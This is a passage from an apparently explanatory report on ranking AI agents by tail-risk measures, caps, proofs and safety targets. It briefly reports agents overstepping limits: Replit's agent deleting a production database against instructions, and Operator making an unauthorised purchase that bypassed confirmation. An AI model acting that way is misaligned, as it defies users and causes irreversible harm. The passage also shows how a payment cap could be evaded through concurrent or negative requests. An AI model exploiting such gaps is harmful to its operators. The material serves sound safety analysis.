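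ES is always subadditive. In the 100 months out of 10,000 with the largest combined loss, the first deployment's losses cannot add up to more than its own 100 largest losses, and the same is true of the second deployment. The average combined loss over those months is therefore at most the sum of the two deployments' averages over their own 100 worst months.

Acerbi and Tasche treat coherence as part of the definition of "risk measure". They liken using VaR to using a barometer to measure temperature, though they would accept a better set of axioms if someone proposed one. Positive homogeneity is the easiest of the four axioms to dispute. A retailer with $1 million in the bank may well regard a loss of $2 million as more than twice as bad as a loss of $1 million, because only the larger loss would bankrupt it. The expected loss also satisfies all four axioms, so coherence rules out VaR but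 gives no reason to prefer ES to a plain average.

### Expected shortfall in a heavy tail

The gap between VaR and ES depends on how heavy the tail is. The simplest heavy-tailed case is the Pareto distribution, which follows a power law from its smallest loss m upwards:

P(L > x) = (m/x)^a for x ≥ m.

Setting this probability to 1 − α and solving for x gives VaR_α = m · (1 − α)^(−1/a). Averaging the quantiles above α then gives

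ES_α = VaR_α · a/(a − 1), if a > 1.

If the 99% VaR is $1,000, ES is $1,500 for a tail index of 3, $2,000 for an index of 2, $3,000 for 1.5 and $11,000 for 1.1. For an index of 1 or less, both ES and the average loss are infinite. The ratio of ES to VaR does not depend on the pattern of smaller losses, as long as the losses beyond the VaR follow the power law.

Under a power law, the ratio of expected shortfall (ES) to value-at-risk (VaR) is the same at every confidence level, because a loss beyond the threshold typically overshoots it by the same proportion however high the threshold is. In a normal distribution with a mean of zero, ES is about 15% above VaR at the 99% level and 9% above it at 99.9%, and the gap keeps shrinking at higher levels. A tester who raises the level and finds that ES stays at twice VaR therefore has evidence of a heavy tail. The power law's index is hard to estimate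 from few large losses, though, and lowering it from 1.5 to 1.1 nearly quadruples ES for a given VaR.

With such an index, an agent's actual ES depends mainly on the cap on its losses. Suppose the index is 0.5 and the 99% VaR is $1,000. If no run can lose more than $1 million, ES is about $62,000. Raising the cap to $1 billion raises ES to about $2 million but leaves VaR unchanged. An operator therefore learns more by finding out the most the agent could lose than by refining the estimate of its tail.

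### Weighting the quantiles

The expected loss, VaR and ES are all weighted averages of the quantiles of the loss. The expected loss gives every quantile equal weight. ES at 99% gives equal weight to the quantiles above 99% and none to those below. VaR puts all the weight on a single quantile. Acerbi proves that a weighted average of quantiles is a coherent risk measure if and only if it meets three conditions: no weight is negative, the weights add up to 1, and a larger loss never gets less weight than a smaller one. He calls measures that meet these conditions spectral risk measures. VaR fails the last condition because it gives no weight to losses beyond its threshold.

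Suppose five test runs lose $0, $0, $20, $100 and $400. Equal weights give the plain average of $104. A more cautious tester might use weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, from the best run to the worst, which gives a weighted average of $4 + $20 + $160 = $184. The weights depend on a run's rank, whereas the function U in Kaplan and Garrick's approach depends on the size of the loss.

Spectral measures can account for losses outside the tail, which ES ignores. An agent that loses $100 in every run has the same 99% ES as Agent A, which loses $100 in a tenth of its runs, because the worst 1% of runs lose $100 each in both cases. If such differences matter, Acerbi recommends giving some weight to every quantile. A measure that is half expected loss and half 99% ES is coherent, and it gives $100 for the agent that always fails and $55 for A. For the retailer's other agents, it gives about $298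 for B, $5,100 for C and $25 for D. Users can choose a different balance, since Acerbi finds no purely financial argument for one weighting over another and treats the choice as an expression of the user's attitude to risk.

### Scoring forecasts of expected shortfall

Suppose two vendors forecast an agent's expected loss, and a year later the retailer wants to know whose forecast was better. It can add up the squared differences between each forecast and the actual losses. Over enough runs, the forecast closer to the true average gets the lower total. Statisticians call a measure elicitable if there is a scoring rule, like this one, under which reporting the measure's true value gives the best expected score.

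VaR is elicitable as long as the quantile is unique. For the 99% VaR, a suitable rule charges the forecaster 1 cent for every dollar by which the forecast exceeds the loss, and 99 cents for every dollar by which the loss exceeds the forecast. For Agent B, the expected charge is lowest when the forecast is the true VaR of $100. That forecast has an expected charge of $5.83 per run, compared with $6.83 for a forecast of $0 and $10.24 for $590.

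The statistician Tilmann Gneiting proved in 2011 that no such rule exists for ES alone. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) explains that his proof rests on a condition every elicitable measure must meet. If two loss distributions have the same value of the measure, any mixture of them must have that value too. This is because the expected score for a mixture is an average of the expected scores for its parts, so a forecast that is best for both parts is also best for the mixture.

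ES does not meet this condition. Agent A has a 99% ES of $100, and so does an agent that loses $50,000 in 0.002% of its runs and nothing in the rest. If the retailer sends half its work to each, 0.001% of all runs lose $50,000 and 5% lose $100, so the ES of the mixture is $149.90. A scoring rule that rewarded the true ES for each agent separately would also reward a forecast of $100 for the mixture, which is $49.90 too low.

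Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel showed, in work published in 2016, that ES is elicitable together with VaR, by a rule that scores the pair. *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2015) turned this result into a practical method, which tests whether one forecaster's average score is significantly better than another's. Gneiting had earlier proved that ES is not elicitable on its own, and some authors concluded that nobody could properly test forecasts of it, which would be a serious objection to using it. The joint method helps to answer that objection. The variance is not elicitable on its own either, and it remains a standard measure.

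*Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) notes, however, that only joint estimates of VaR and ES are comparable in this way, so both vendors would have to supply both figures. The paper also describes the expectile, which is coherent and elicitable on its own. An expectile is the forecast that minimises squared errors when errors on one side count more than errors on the other. When both sides count equally, it is the expected loss. But expectiles are harder to explain to an operator than the average of the worst 1%, and the paper still concludes that ES and other spectral measures have the most satisfying properties.

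The retailer may also want only to check whether a single forecast fits the losses that occurred, which banks call backtesting. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) reports that Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely defined a separate notion of "backtestability", which ES satisfies. The paper's own method tests ES indirectly, by testing VaR at several levels at once. This is reasonable for portfolios, whose quantiles rise smoothly, but it could miss an agent's rare disasters. Agent B's VaR is $100 at 99%, 99.25%, 99.5% and 99.75%, so an average over these levels would be $100, far below its ES of $590.

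### The choice of level and the Basel change

The level of ES is a convention, and the results depend heavily on it:

| Agent | 90% ES | 99% ES | 99.99% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| B | $69 | $590 | $5,000 |
| C | $1,010 | $10,099 | $1,000,000 |
| D | $5 | $50 | $5,000 |

B looks better than A at 90% and worse at 99%. D is the best agent at 99% and fifty times worse than A at 99.99%. Acerbi and Tasche prove that ES, at least, is continuous in the level and never falls as the level rises, whereas VaR can jump. C's VaR, for example, is $100 at 99.99% and $1,000,000 at any higher level. A retailer can therefore plot ES against the level, which avoids choosing an arbitrary level but no longer gives a single number.

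For agents that rarely fail, a level of 99% may be too low for ES to add anything to the expected loss. If an agent causes a loss in no more than 1% of its runs, all of its losses fall within the worst 1%, and its 99% ES is exactly 100 times its expected loss. This is true of both C and D. Ranking such agents by 99% ES per run therefore always gives the same order as ranking them by expected loss. To learn more about their tails, the retailer needs a higher level or a longer accounting unit, such as a year.

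The Basel Committee used to base the capital banks needed for market risk, the risk of losing money because prices move, on 99% VaR. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, the Committee judged that VaR did not capture tail risk, since a bank could hold positions with enormous losses just beyond the threshold without needing more capital. Its 2016 standard replaced 99% VaR with 97.5% ES, which reflects both the probability and the size of losses beyond the threshold.

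The Committee lowered the level so that the new measure would capture a broadly similar amount of risk, and it expected results to be more stable and less dependent on extreme outliers. For normally distributed losses with a mean of zero, the two measures are almost equal, with 99% VaR at 2.33 standard deviations and 97.5% ES at 2.34. Under a heavier-tailed Pareto distribution, 97.5% ES is about 26% higher than 99% VaR when the tail index is 2, and about 63% higher when it is 1.5. The new rule therefore requires more capital mainly from banks whose losses have heavy tails. The Committee kept VaR for backtesting, where a supervisor only needs to count the days on which losses exceeded it.

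The match between 99% VaR and 97.5% ES does not hold for agents. Agent C's 99% VaR is $0 and its 97.5% ES is about $4,040. Agent B's ES falls from $590 at the 99% level to $276 at the 97.5% level, because the worst 2.5% of its runs include some that cost nothing. A bank would in any case count an agent's mistakes as operational risk. The Committee's standardised approach calculates capital for that risk from the bank's income and past losses, not from VaR or ES.

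## Worst-case bounds

The higher the level of expected shortfall (ES), the fewer of the worst runs it averages over. At a high enough level, it averages over only the very worst runs and equals the maximum loss, the largest amount any run can lose. The table shows where this happens for the retailer's agents.

| Agent | Maximum loss | Probability of that loss | ES equals the maximum from |
|---|---|---|---|
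| A | $100 | 10% | 90% |
| B | $5,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| C | $1,000,000 | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| D | $50,000 | 0.001% | 99.999% |

Agent D's ES, for example, is $50 at 99%, $500 at 99.9%, $5,000 at 99.99% and $50,000 at 99.999%. It stays at $50,000 at higher levels because every run in the average loses that amount. For losses that vary continuously, ES only approaches the maximum as the level approaches 100%. A fitted power law has no maximum, so its ES grows without limit as the level rises.

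Two deployments can never lose more together than the sum of their separate maximum losses, whether or not their failures are linked. The combined VaR of the two $1 million deployments depended on whether they shared a fault, but their combined maximum loss is $2 million either way.

The retailer knows these maxima because the example lists every possible loss. For a real agent, a figure labelled "worst case" may be the largest loss observed in a test, a limit that the agent's environment enforces, or the result of a mathematical proof. The test result is not a bound, and the other two are bounds only under conditions that an operator has to check.

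### The largest loss in a test

A tester who runs an agent 1,000 times and reports the largest loss has shown that the agent can lose at least that much, but the buyer wants to know the most it can lose. In 1,000 runs, Agent B has a 37% chance of never making a double payment, in which case its largest recorded loss is almost certainly $100, the same as A's. Agent D has a 99% chance of showing no loss at all. More runs can raise the largest recorded loss but can't lower it. If conditions stay the same, the next run has at most a 1 in 1,001 chance of exceeding the largest loss from the first 1,000, but those runs don't limit how large the new loss could be.

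Searching for failures works better than waiting for them to occur. DeepMind (2019) notes that the usual practice, training a system on one data set and testing it on another, measures average-case performance. For the worst case, it describes adversarial testing, which searches for inputs that make the system fail, along with robust learning and formal verification.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a version of this search in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016). Before each real task, the developer runs the agent in every possible environment. If any run ends in a catastrophe, the developer adds it to the training data with a reward of −1 and starts the search again. Christiano argues that this process must finish if the agent learns competently, but the number of environments to search grows exponentially. As a practical substitute, he proposes an adversary, a second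 learner rewarded for causing catastrophes. The agent moves on to the real task once the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row.

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tried several adversarial training techniques on a language-generation task, including a tool that helps people find failures. Such a search can reveal that the worst case is worse than anyone thought. If it finds nothing, that shows only that this adversary failed within its budget. Christiano doubts that the method can work on its own. The search also doesn't measure how likely a failure is in ordinary use. If an adversary makes Agent C destroy the database in one attempt out of 50, it doesn't follow that ordinary customers would cause this in 2% of runs.

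### Limits that the environment enforces

A cap is a limit on loss that does not depend on how the agent behaves. For example, a payment service can refuse transfers above $1,000, a database can deny an agent's account the right to delete tables, and a backup can reduce the loss from damage the agent does. To set caps, the operator lists the ways the agent could cause a loss and puts a control on each one. No run can then cause a loss above the limit through those routes, even if an attacker takes control of the model or the vendor replaces it with a worse one.

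Suppose the retailer keeps a backup of its customer database and can restore it for $1,000, so no run of Agent C can lose more than that. C's expected loss becomes

0.99% × $100 + 0.01% × $1,000 = $0.99 + $0.10 = $1.09,

down from $100.99. Its 99% ES falls from $10,099 to $109. Its error rate stays at 1%, because the agent destroys the database as often as before, so a benchmark that counts errors would give no credit for the backup. The retailer can set this cap without knowing how often C destroys the database. It needs the probability only to work out what the cap is worth, which is $99.90 per run.

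The $1.09 figure assumes that restoring always works. If it fails one time in 100, C's expected loss is about $2.09, still a small fraction of the original, but the maximum loss is again $1,000,000. An operator who has practised restoring a backup has good reason to expect it to work, but an untested backup can't be relied on to cap the loss.

Other caps fail because they don't cover every way an agent can cause a loss. A payment limit doesn't stop an agent from leaking customer files, and a backup cannot make leaked data secret again. The limit may also apply to the wrong unit. If the payment service limits each transfer to $1,000, an agent can still lose $50,000 in 50 transfers, and a limit of $1,000 per run still allows a loss of $100 million over 100,000 runs. Limits and backups also fail to cap losses if the agent's account can raise the limit or delete the backup.

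Instructions to the agent may make a disaster less likely, but they do not cap the loss either, because the agent can disobey them. Rabanser and colleagues note that Replit's agent deleted the production database despite instructions that forbade it, and that OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, made an unauthorised purchase that bypassed the user's confirmation. A confirmation step limits the loss only if the payment service itself blocks unconfirmed payments.

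Caps also prevent an agent from doing some legitimate work, which the loss figures don't include. A retailer that limits its agent's payments to $1,000 has to find someone else to pay its $5,000 invoices.

Aviation rules cap the effect of a failure where its probability is hard to establish. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), discusses a rule that a single failure in the brakes may at most double an airplane's stopping distance. Manufacturers whose brakes meet this rule do not have to estimate how probable such a failure is. According to the FAA, brake failures happen in such varied circumstances that nobody could determine their frequency or outcome in a structured way, and the limit gives enough safety without that analysis.

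### Proofs that a state cannot be reached

A proof can establish a limit on a system's behavior that refusing a single action does not enforce. The proof requires a mathematical model of the system and its environment, a specification of the forbidden states, and an argument that no sequence of steps leads to any of them.

Suppose the retailer wants to limit an agent's total payments in a run to $1,000. A small program, the gateway, keeps a running total s, which starts at zero. When the agent requests a payment p, the gateway checks whether

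s + p ≤ 1,000.

If a requested payment p would keep the total paid, s, within the limit, the payment system makes the payment and adds p to s. Otherwise it refuses and leaves s unchanged. The total starts within the limit and no step can take it above the limit, so no sequence of requests can either. This holds for any agent, however badly it behaves, because the proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its requests.

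The model assumes that the gateway handles one request at a time. If two requests for $400 arrive together when the total is $600, the gateway may check both before it updates the total, and the run then pays out $1,400. The model also assumes that payments are positive. A request for −$500 passes the check and lowers the recorded total, which lets the agent pay out an extra $500 even if no money came back. In both cases the proof is still valid for the gateway in the model, but it doesn't apply to the one the retailer is running.

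The specification can also be too narrow. Ten wrong refunds of $100 each satisfy it, because it limits the total amount refunded but does not require that the money go to the right people.

It is more practical to prove a limit for the controls around an agent, such as a gateway of a few lines of code, because this is much easier than proving one for the agent itself. A large language model has billions of parameters and accepts almost any text as input, and nobody has a complete mathematical description of the harm it should avoid.

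Even then, a worst-case bound needs some assumption about the outside world. Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* assumes that some way of behaving never leads to a catastrophe, whatever the environment does. A reader objected that this is impossible if the environment can do anything and the judge looks only at outcomes. For example, a disk failure could destroy the retailer's database even though the agent did nothing wrong. The reader suggested restricting what the environment can do, or judging the agent's decisions along with the outcomes. Restricting the environment gives a bound on losses that holds only under those restrictions, while judging decisions bounds the agent's fault but not the retailer's loss.

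*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* offers a guarantee for a system that learns as it works. Its algorithm can ask a person for help a limited number of times, and does so in situations very different from those it has met before. Under conditions the paper calls mild, the algorithm provably avoids catastrophe while needing less help over time. This approach suits dangers that look unfamiliar, but it would be less useful for an agent that destroys a database while carrying out a request that looks like hundreds of earlier ones.

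### Low stakes and high stakes

Whether an operator needs a worst-case bound depends on how much harm one mistake can do. In the AXRP interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler credits Christiano with dividing the AI alignment problem along this line. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour over a long period matters. That period must be much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. If customers start to phrase their refund requests differently and Agent A misreads them, the retailer loses some refunds of $100 each, retrains the agent and carries on.

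Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be a limit on how much difference one decision can make, assuming the system behaves well afterwards. Let k be the number of decisions that pass before retraining on new data takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total shortfall, compared with a system that always behaves as intended, within a constant multiple of

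ρ · k · √T.

This is ρk/√T per decision, which shrinks as the system makes more decisions. Suppose each run is one decision, the constant is 1 and retraining takes effect after ten runs. If a run can lose at most $100, the shortfall over a million runs is at most $1 per run. If a run can lose $1,000,000, the bound is $10,000 per run, and reducing it to $1 takes 100 trillion runs. Such a guarantee is worthless to a retailer that uses Agent C. The standard proof also covers only convex problems. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and Christiano only expects a similar result to hold for it.

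Since ρ describes what the environment allows, an operator can lower it with caps. The $1,000 backup reduces C's limit in this calculation from $10,000 to $10 per run. But a low-stakes deployment can still do harm. Christiano warns that a situation can deteriorate in thousands of small steps, none of which people understand. An agent that slightly corrupts a customer record in every run could make the database unusable before anyone noticed, and retraining would not help if the people checking its work could not recognise the errors.

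In a high-stakes setting, a single failure can be catastrophic. In their NeurIPS slides, Ziegler and colleagues recommend aiming for good average-case performance when stakes are low and avoiding worst-case failures when stakes are high. Christiano defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. He scores a learning method by the probability of a catastrophe and the total reward if none occurs.

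Despite the words "even once", this scoring allows a nonzero probability of catastrophe, and it does not measure how large the catastrophe is. High stakes are therefore a reason to treat disasters separately from ordinary errors, but they do not determine whether the operator should choose the agent with the smallest maximum loss.

### Ranking agents by their maximum

Ranked by the maximum, Agent A comes first, followed by B, D and C. The best argument for this ranking is that it uses no probabilities, which are the least certain inputs for rare events. The FAA takes a similar approach to some emergency cabin equipment. The probability of an evacuation depends on too many factors to determine, so the agency requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

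Probabilities can also change after testing. If one unusual invoice format makes C destroy the database, 0.01% is only how often that format arrives by chance, and an attacker who discovers it can send it every day. The maximum loss also matters to a retailer with $20,000 in reserve, which can survive any single run of A or B but not D's one possible mistake.

However, the maximum counts a remote possibility the same as a frequent one. It ranks A above D, although D has the lower error rate, expected loss, 99% VaR and 99% ES. ES ranks A higher only at levels above 99.5%. The maximum would still rank A higher if D made its mistake in one run out of a trillion. It would even rank an agent that loses $100 in every run above D, although that agent's expected loss is 200 times D's. Few retailers would pay that much to rule out a loss that occurs on average once in 100,000 runs.

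The maximum is also hard to establish in practice. A's maximum of $100 is an assumption of the example. If all four agents had permission to delete the database, the retailer would need a proof that A never does so. Without one, the only limit on A's loss would be what its permissions allow, which is at least $1,000,000 and the same for all four agents. The maximum then could not rank them. It is more useful for deciding which permissions to grant than for choosing between agents.

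### Probability targets in aviation and functional safety

Aviation regulators do not rank designs by the worst that could happen, since almost any airliner can crash. The FAA instead sorts failure conditions by severity and allows each class a maximum average probability per flight hour:

| Class | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | slightly smaller safety margins | about 1 in 1,000 |
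| Major | much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | multiple deaths, usually loss of the airplane | about 1 in a billion |

The FAA calls a failure with a probability of one in a billion per flight hour "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to occur during the operating life of all airplanes of one type. If a type flies 100 million hours in total, such a failure occurs 0.1 times on average. The target limits how often catastrophes happen but not how large they are, because an accident with two deaths belongs to the same class as one with 300.

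In addition to numerical targets, the FAA requires that no single failure result in a catastrophic failure condition. Meeting the targets provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. The agency considers a purely quantitative analysis generally insufficient because its inputs are uncertain.

Testing alone could hardly show a failure rate of one in a billion, because it would take too many failure-free runs. Engineers can instead calculate such low rates from the rates of more common failures. If two independent components each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion. This calculation doesn't hold if one cause can disable both, so the FAA also expects manufacturers to look for common causes. The same problem can arise when one copy of a language model checks another, since both may misread the same invoice in the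 same way.

Functional safety sets probability targets for protective systems, such as a control that shuts a valve when the pressure in a tank rises too high. The main standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission's *IEC 61508*, defines four safety integrity levels, with separate failure targets for functions that act only occasionally and those that act often or continuously. At the highest level, a function that acts occasionally may fail once in every 10,000 to 100,000 times it is needed. One that acts often or continuously may have one dangerous failure in every 100 million to one billion hours.

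Rabanser and colleagues cite this level and the FAA's catastrophic-failure target as examples of "bounded harm even when failures occur", but both limit the probability of failure. The FAA's brake rule would be a better example because it limits what a failure can do. The paper also gives the limit for the highest integrity level as one in 100,000, which is the stricter end of the range for functions that are used only occasionally.

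The standard's approach is still useful for agents because it accounts for the possibility that the protection fails. If the retailer's backup fails in one restoration out of 1,000, Agent C permanently destroys the database in one run out of 10 million, compared with one in 10,000 without the backup. The guide *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004) adds that protective functions are only one way to deal with a hazard, and that removing or reducing the hazard through design is of primary importance. For the retailer, that would mean denying the agent permission to delete the database.

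The remaining difficulty is finding the backup's failure probability. A presentation by IEC (2022) distinguishes random hardware failures, which come from wear and other degradation, from systematic failures, such as software errors, wrong specifications and human mistakes. Designers in the 1970s concentrated on random failures, but complex systems required much more attention to systematic ones. A misconfigured backup is a systematic failure. If it leaves out one table of customer records, it will fail every time the retailer needs that table, however reliable the disks are.

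## When two agents change places in the ranking

For Agents A, B and C, the five measures produce four different rankings:

| Measure | A | B | C | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 2% | 1% | C, B, A |
| Expected loss | $10.00 | $6.90 | $100.99 | B, A, C |
| 99% VaR | $100 | $100 | $0 | C, then A and B tied |
| 99% ES | $100 | $590 | $10,099 | A, B, C |
| Maximum loss | $100 | $5,000 | $1,000,000 | A, B, C |

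A retailer that chooses by error rate buys C, one that chooses by expected loss buys B, and one that chooses by 99% ES buys A. The rankings differ because the measures give different weights to rare and common losses. More careful calculation would not remove the differences, because every figure in the table is exact. But the retailer can calculate the price, probability or level at which two agents change places, which shows how robust a ranking is.

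### Rarer errors that cost more

Expected loss is the error rate times the average loss per error, so an agent that makes errors 1/n as often as another has the higher expected loss if its average loss per error is more than n times as large. C makes errors a tenth as often as A, but its average loss per error is 101 times as large, so C ranks above A on error rate and below A on expected loss. C and B also change places, because C makes errors half as often as B but its average loss per error is 29 times as large. B ranks above A on both measures, because it makes errors a fifth as often and its average loss per error is only 3.45 times as large.

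C would have a lower expected loss than A if the database were worth less than $90,100, and a lower expected loss than B if it were worth less than $59,100. C would therefore still come last if the retailer's estimate of $1,000,000 were ten times too high. At the original estimate, C would beat A only if it destroyed the database less than once in about 111,000 runs, instead of once in 10,000.

### How the level decides between A and B

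The change in ranking between expected loss and ES is easiest to see in total losses. Suppose A and B each complete 10,000 runs, and every loss occurs in exact proportion to its probability. The table shows the total losses from each agent's worst runs.

| Worst runs out of 10,000 | Total loss, A | Total loss, B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| 100 | $10,000 | $59,000 |
| 200 | $20,000 | $69,000 |
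| 690 | $69,000 | $69,000 |
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $69,000 |
| 10,000 | $100,000 | $69,000 |

ES is the total in a row divided by the number of runs in that row. The second row gives the 99% figures of $100 and $590. The last row gives the expected losses of $10 and $6.90, since expected loss is ES at a level of 0%. B's ten double payments make its total much higher than A's at the top of the table. B's total stops growing after 200 runs, while A's wrong refunds keep increasing its total until 1,000 runs. The totals are equal at 690 runs, or 6.9% of all runs, so B has the lower ES at levels below 93.1% and A has the lower ES at levels above it.

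Two common levels, 90% and 95%, lie on opposite sides of this point. B ranks ahead of A at 90%, but at 95% B's ES is $138 and A's is $100. Two consultants who both recommend ES could therefore recommend different agents if one uses 90% and the other uses 95%.

Whether the ranking changes also depends on how much B's double payment costs. At the 99% level, A has the lower ES whenever that error costs more than $100, because A never loses more than $100. A has the lower expected loss only when the error costs more than $8,100, since 1.9% of $100 plus 0.1% of $8,100 equals A's expected loss of $10. The two measures therefore rank the agents differently only when the error costs between $100 and $8,100. The example's $5,000 is in this range, but if each double payment also took $3,500 of staff time and legal fees to sort out, A would rank better on both measures.

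### Agent D and very high levels

Agent D leads on most measures, so it may seem to settle the choice, but it falls behind A at very high levels of ES. If all of an agent's errors fit within the worst share s of its runs, its ES over that share is its expected loss divided by s. A's ES is $100 whenever s is 10% or less. The two are therefore equal when

s = E[L] / $100.

For D, this is $0.50 / $100 = 0.5%, so D and A change places at a level of 99.5%. For B, it is $6.90 / $100 = 6.9%, so B and A change places at 93.1%. D and B change places only at 99.99%, where both have an ES of $5,000.

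D's lead at 99% depends on a very small probability. If D sent a payment to the wrong account in two runs out of 100,000 instead of one, its 99% ES would rise from $50 to $100, the same as A's. With three such runs, it would be $150, and A would rank higher. D's expected loss would then be $1.50, still far below A's $10. Ranking by expected loss is therefore much less sensitive to this probability than ranking by 99% ES, and few retailers could tell an error rate of one in 100,000 runs from a rate of three in 100,000.

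### When no flip can occur

Some pairs of agents cannot change places under any reasonable measure. This happens when one agent has first-order stochastic dominance over the other, meaning that its quantile is at or below the other's at every level. D dominates C in this way. D's quantile is $0 up to the 99.999% level and $50,000 above it, while C's is $0 up to 99%, $100 up to 99.99% and $1,000,000 above that.

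C cannot then have a lower risk than D under any measure that depends only on the loss distribution and is monotone. A measure is monotone if an agent that never loses more than another in the same circumstances has no higher risk. If we draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and give each agent the loss at its own u-quantile, each agent's loss distribution stays the same, and D never loses more than C in any draw. A monotone measure must therefore give D a risk no higher than C's. This applies to expected loss, VaR and ES at every level, and the maximum loss, as well as to the error rate if every error causes a loss. The two agents can still tie, as C and D do with a 99% VaR of $0.

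Both conditions matter. The standard deviation is not monotone, because it measures the spread of losses, not their size. Nitsure and colleagues, who define dominance for scores where higher is better, note that combining the mean with the standard deviation, as is usual in machine learning, is inconsistent with dominance. For example, an agent that loses $100 in every run is no better than A at any quantile, but its standard deviation is zero and A's is $30. A tester who adds four standard deviations to the average gets $130 for A and $100 for the agent that always fails. The other condition excludes measures that depend on when a loss happens. If D's wrong payments tended to coincide with the retailer's other losses, the retailer could have a reason to avoid D that does not appear in D's loss distribution.

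A weaker condition covers more pairs. If one agent's ES is no higher than the other's at every level, it has second-order stochastic dominance. Expected loss must then agree with ES at all levels, and so must every mixture of them, including Acerbi's spectral measures. Checking this doesn't require infinitely many levels. The running totals of the worst runs grow in straight segments, so it is enough to compare them where either agent's loss per run changes:

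| Worst runs out of 10,000 | Total loss, A | Total loss, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $1,000,000 |
| 100 | $10,000 | $1,009,900 |
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $1,009,900 |
| 10,000 | $100,000 | $1,009,900 |

A's total is lower in every row, so A dominates C in this second sense. C still has the lower error rate and the lower 99% VaR, which is possible because second-order dominance does not guarantee a lower value on either measure.

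The difference comes from Kaplan and Garrick's function U, which measures how bad a loss of each size is. If one agent second-order dominates another, it does at least as well on the average of every U in which each further dollar of loss is at least as bad as the one before. Nitsure and colleagues give the equivalent result for gains, where every risk-averse person who prefers larger outcomes chooses the dominant option. The guarantee doesn't cover the error rate or the capped safety score, because their U stops rising while losses still grow, and both rank C above A. A retailer that minds the millionth dollar of a loss at least as much as the first has no reason to choose C over A based on their losses.

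The six pairs of agents compare as follows:

| Pair | Quantiles | ES |
|---|---|---|
| C and D | D's never higher | D's always lower |
| A and C | cross | A's always lower |
| B and C | cross | B's always lower |
| A and B | cross | B's lower up to 93.1%, then A's |
| A and D | cross | D's lower up to 99.5%, then A's |
| B and D | cross | D's lower up to 99.99%, then B's |

The retailer can therefore rule out C before it chooses a level or decides how cautious to be, but the choice among A, B and D depends on those decisions.

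Dominance is hard to establish with test data because it has to hold at every level. Nitsure and colleagues therefore use a relaxed version that measures how badly dominance fails. For second-order dominance, they square the gaps between two models' running totals and calculate what share of the sum comes from levels where the supposedly better model is worse. A share of 0 means full dominance, and when only two models are compared, a share below 0.5 is enough to prefer the supposedly better one.

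For B against A, the share is about 0.09, so B clearly wins on this test. A is better at every level above 93.1%, but this has little effect on the result because those levels cover only a small part of the range. A retailer worried about the worst 1% of runs would get the wrong answer from this test. The theory behind the significance tests also assumes that scores vary continuously, which does not fit an agent that loses exactly $0 in most runs.

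### Flips in scores of written answers

The invented agents were designed to produce flips, and comparisons of real language models show fewer of them. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, tested 11 models on 901 prompts about socially sensitive subjects. Three language models judged each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical faults and unreliable claims, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers combined these four scores, h₁ to h₄, into one risk score:

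L = −Σ log(1 − hᵢ).

An answer that scores 0.5 on all four has a risk of about 2.8, and one that scores 0.9 on bias and 0 on the rest has a risk of about 2.3. Each model has a mean risk and a 95% CVaR, which is the average risk over roughly the worst 45 prompts. The CVaR comes from the shortcut formula that fails for the retailer's agents, but the formula causes little error here because the scores take many different values.

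The two measures rank nine of the 11 models identically. The other two, which are next to each other, change places:

| Model | Mean risk (95% interval) | 95% CVaR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 (0.387 to 0.516) | 3.782 (3.301 to 4.247) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 (0.402 to 0.524) | 3.499 (3.152 to 3.831) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a slightly lower mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Gemini 1.5 Pro has the lower tail average. This change in ranking could be due to chance, because the two agents' bootstrap intervals overlap heavily under both measures. A bootstrap recalculates the results many times on prompts drawn at random from the original set.

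Abhishek and colleagues point out that overlap alone does not prove that two models are equal. Because all models answered the same prompts, comparing their differences is more precise. That comparison separated 44 of the 55 pairs by CVaR. The researchers list six of the other 11 pairs, and this pair is not among those six. But even if the difference in CVaR is real, the means are so close that they give little reason to prefer either model.

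The paper's own example of a flip is a different pair, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat. These models do not change places, since they rank seventh and eighth under both measures, and the interval for their difference in CVaR includes zero. The abstract also says that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in tail exposure. In the results, however, any two models whose CVaR differs by a factor of two or more also differ in mean risk by a factor of at least 2.8. The study's evidence for tail measures is therefore weaker than the paper suggests.

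The rankings agree partly because the worst 5% of prompts account for between about a fifth and just over half of each model's mean risk, so a model with a bad tail usually has a high mean. The other prompts still contribute a large part of the mean, whereas nearly all of Agent C's expected loss comes from the destroyed database. The prompts also all concern sensitive subjects, which makes failures more common than in ordinary use.

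For these models, other choices in the study affect the ranking at least as much as whether a tester averages all prompts or only the worst ones. Replacing the 95% level with 90% or 97.5% also changes the order of one pair in each case. Scoring each answer by the worst of its four harms instead of their combined risk has a larger effect, changing the order of four pairs according to the reported rank correlation.

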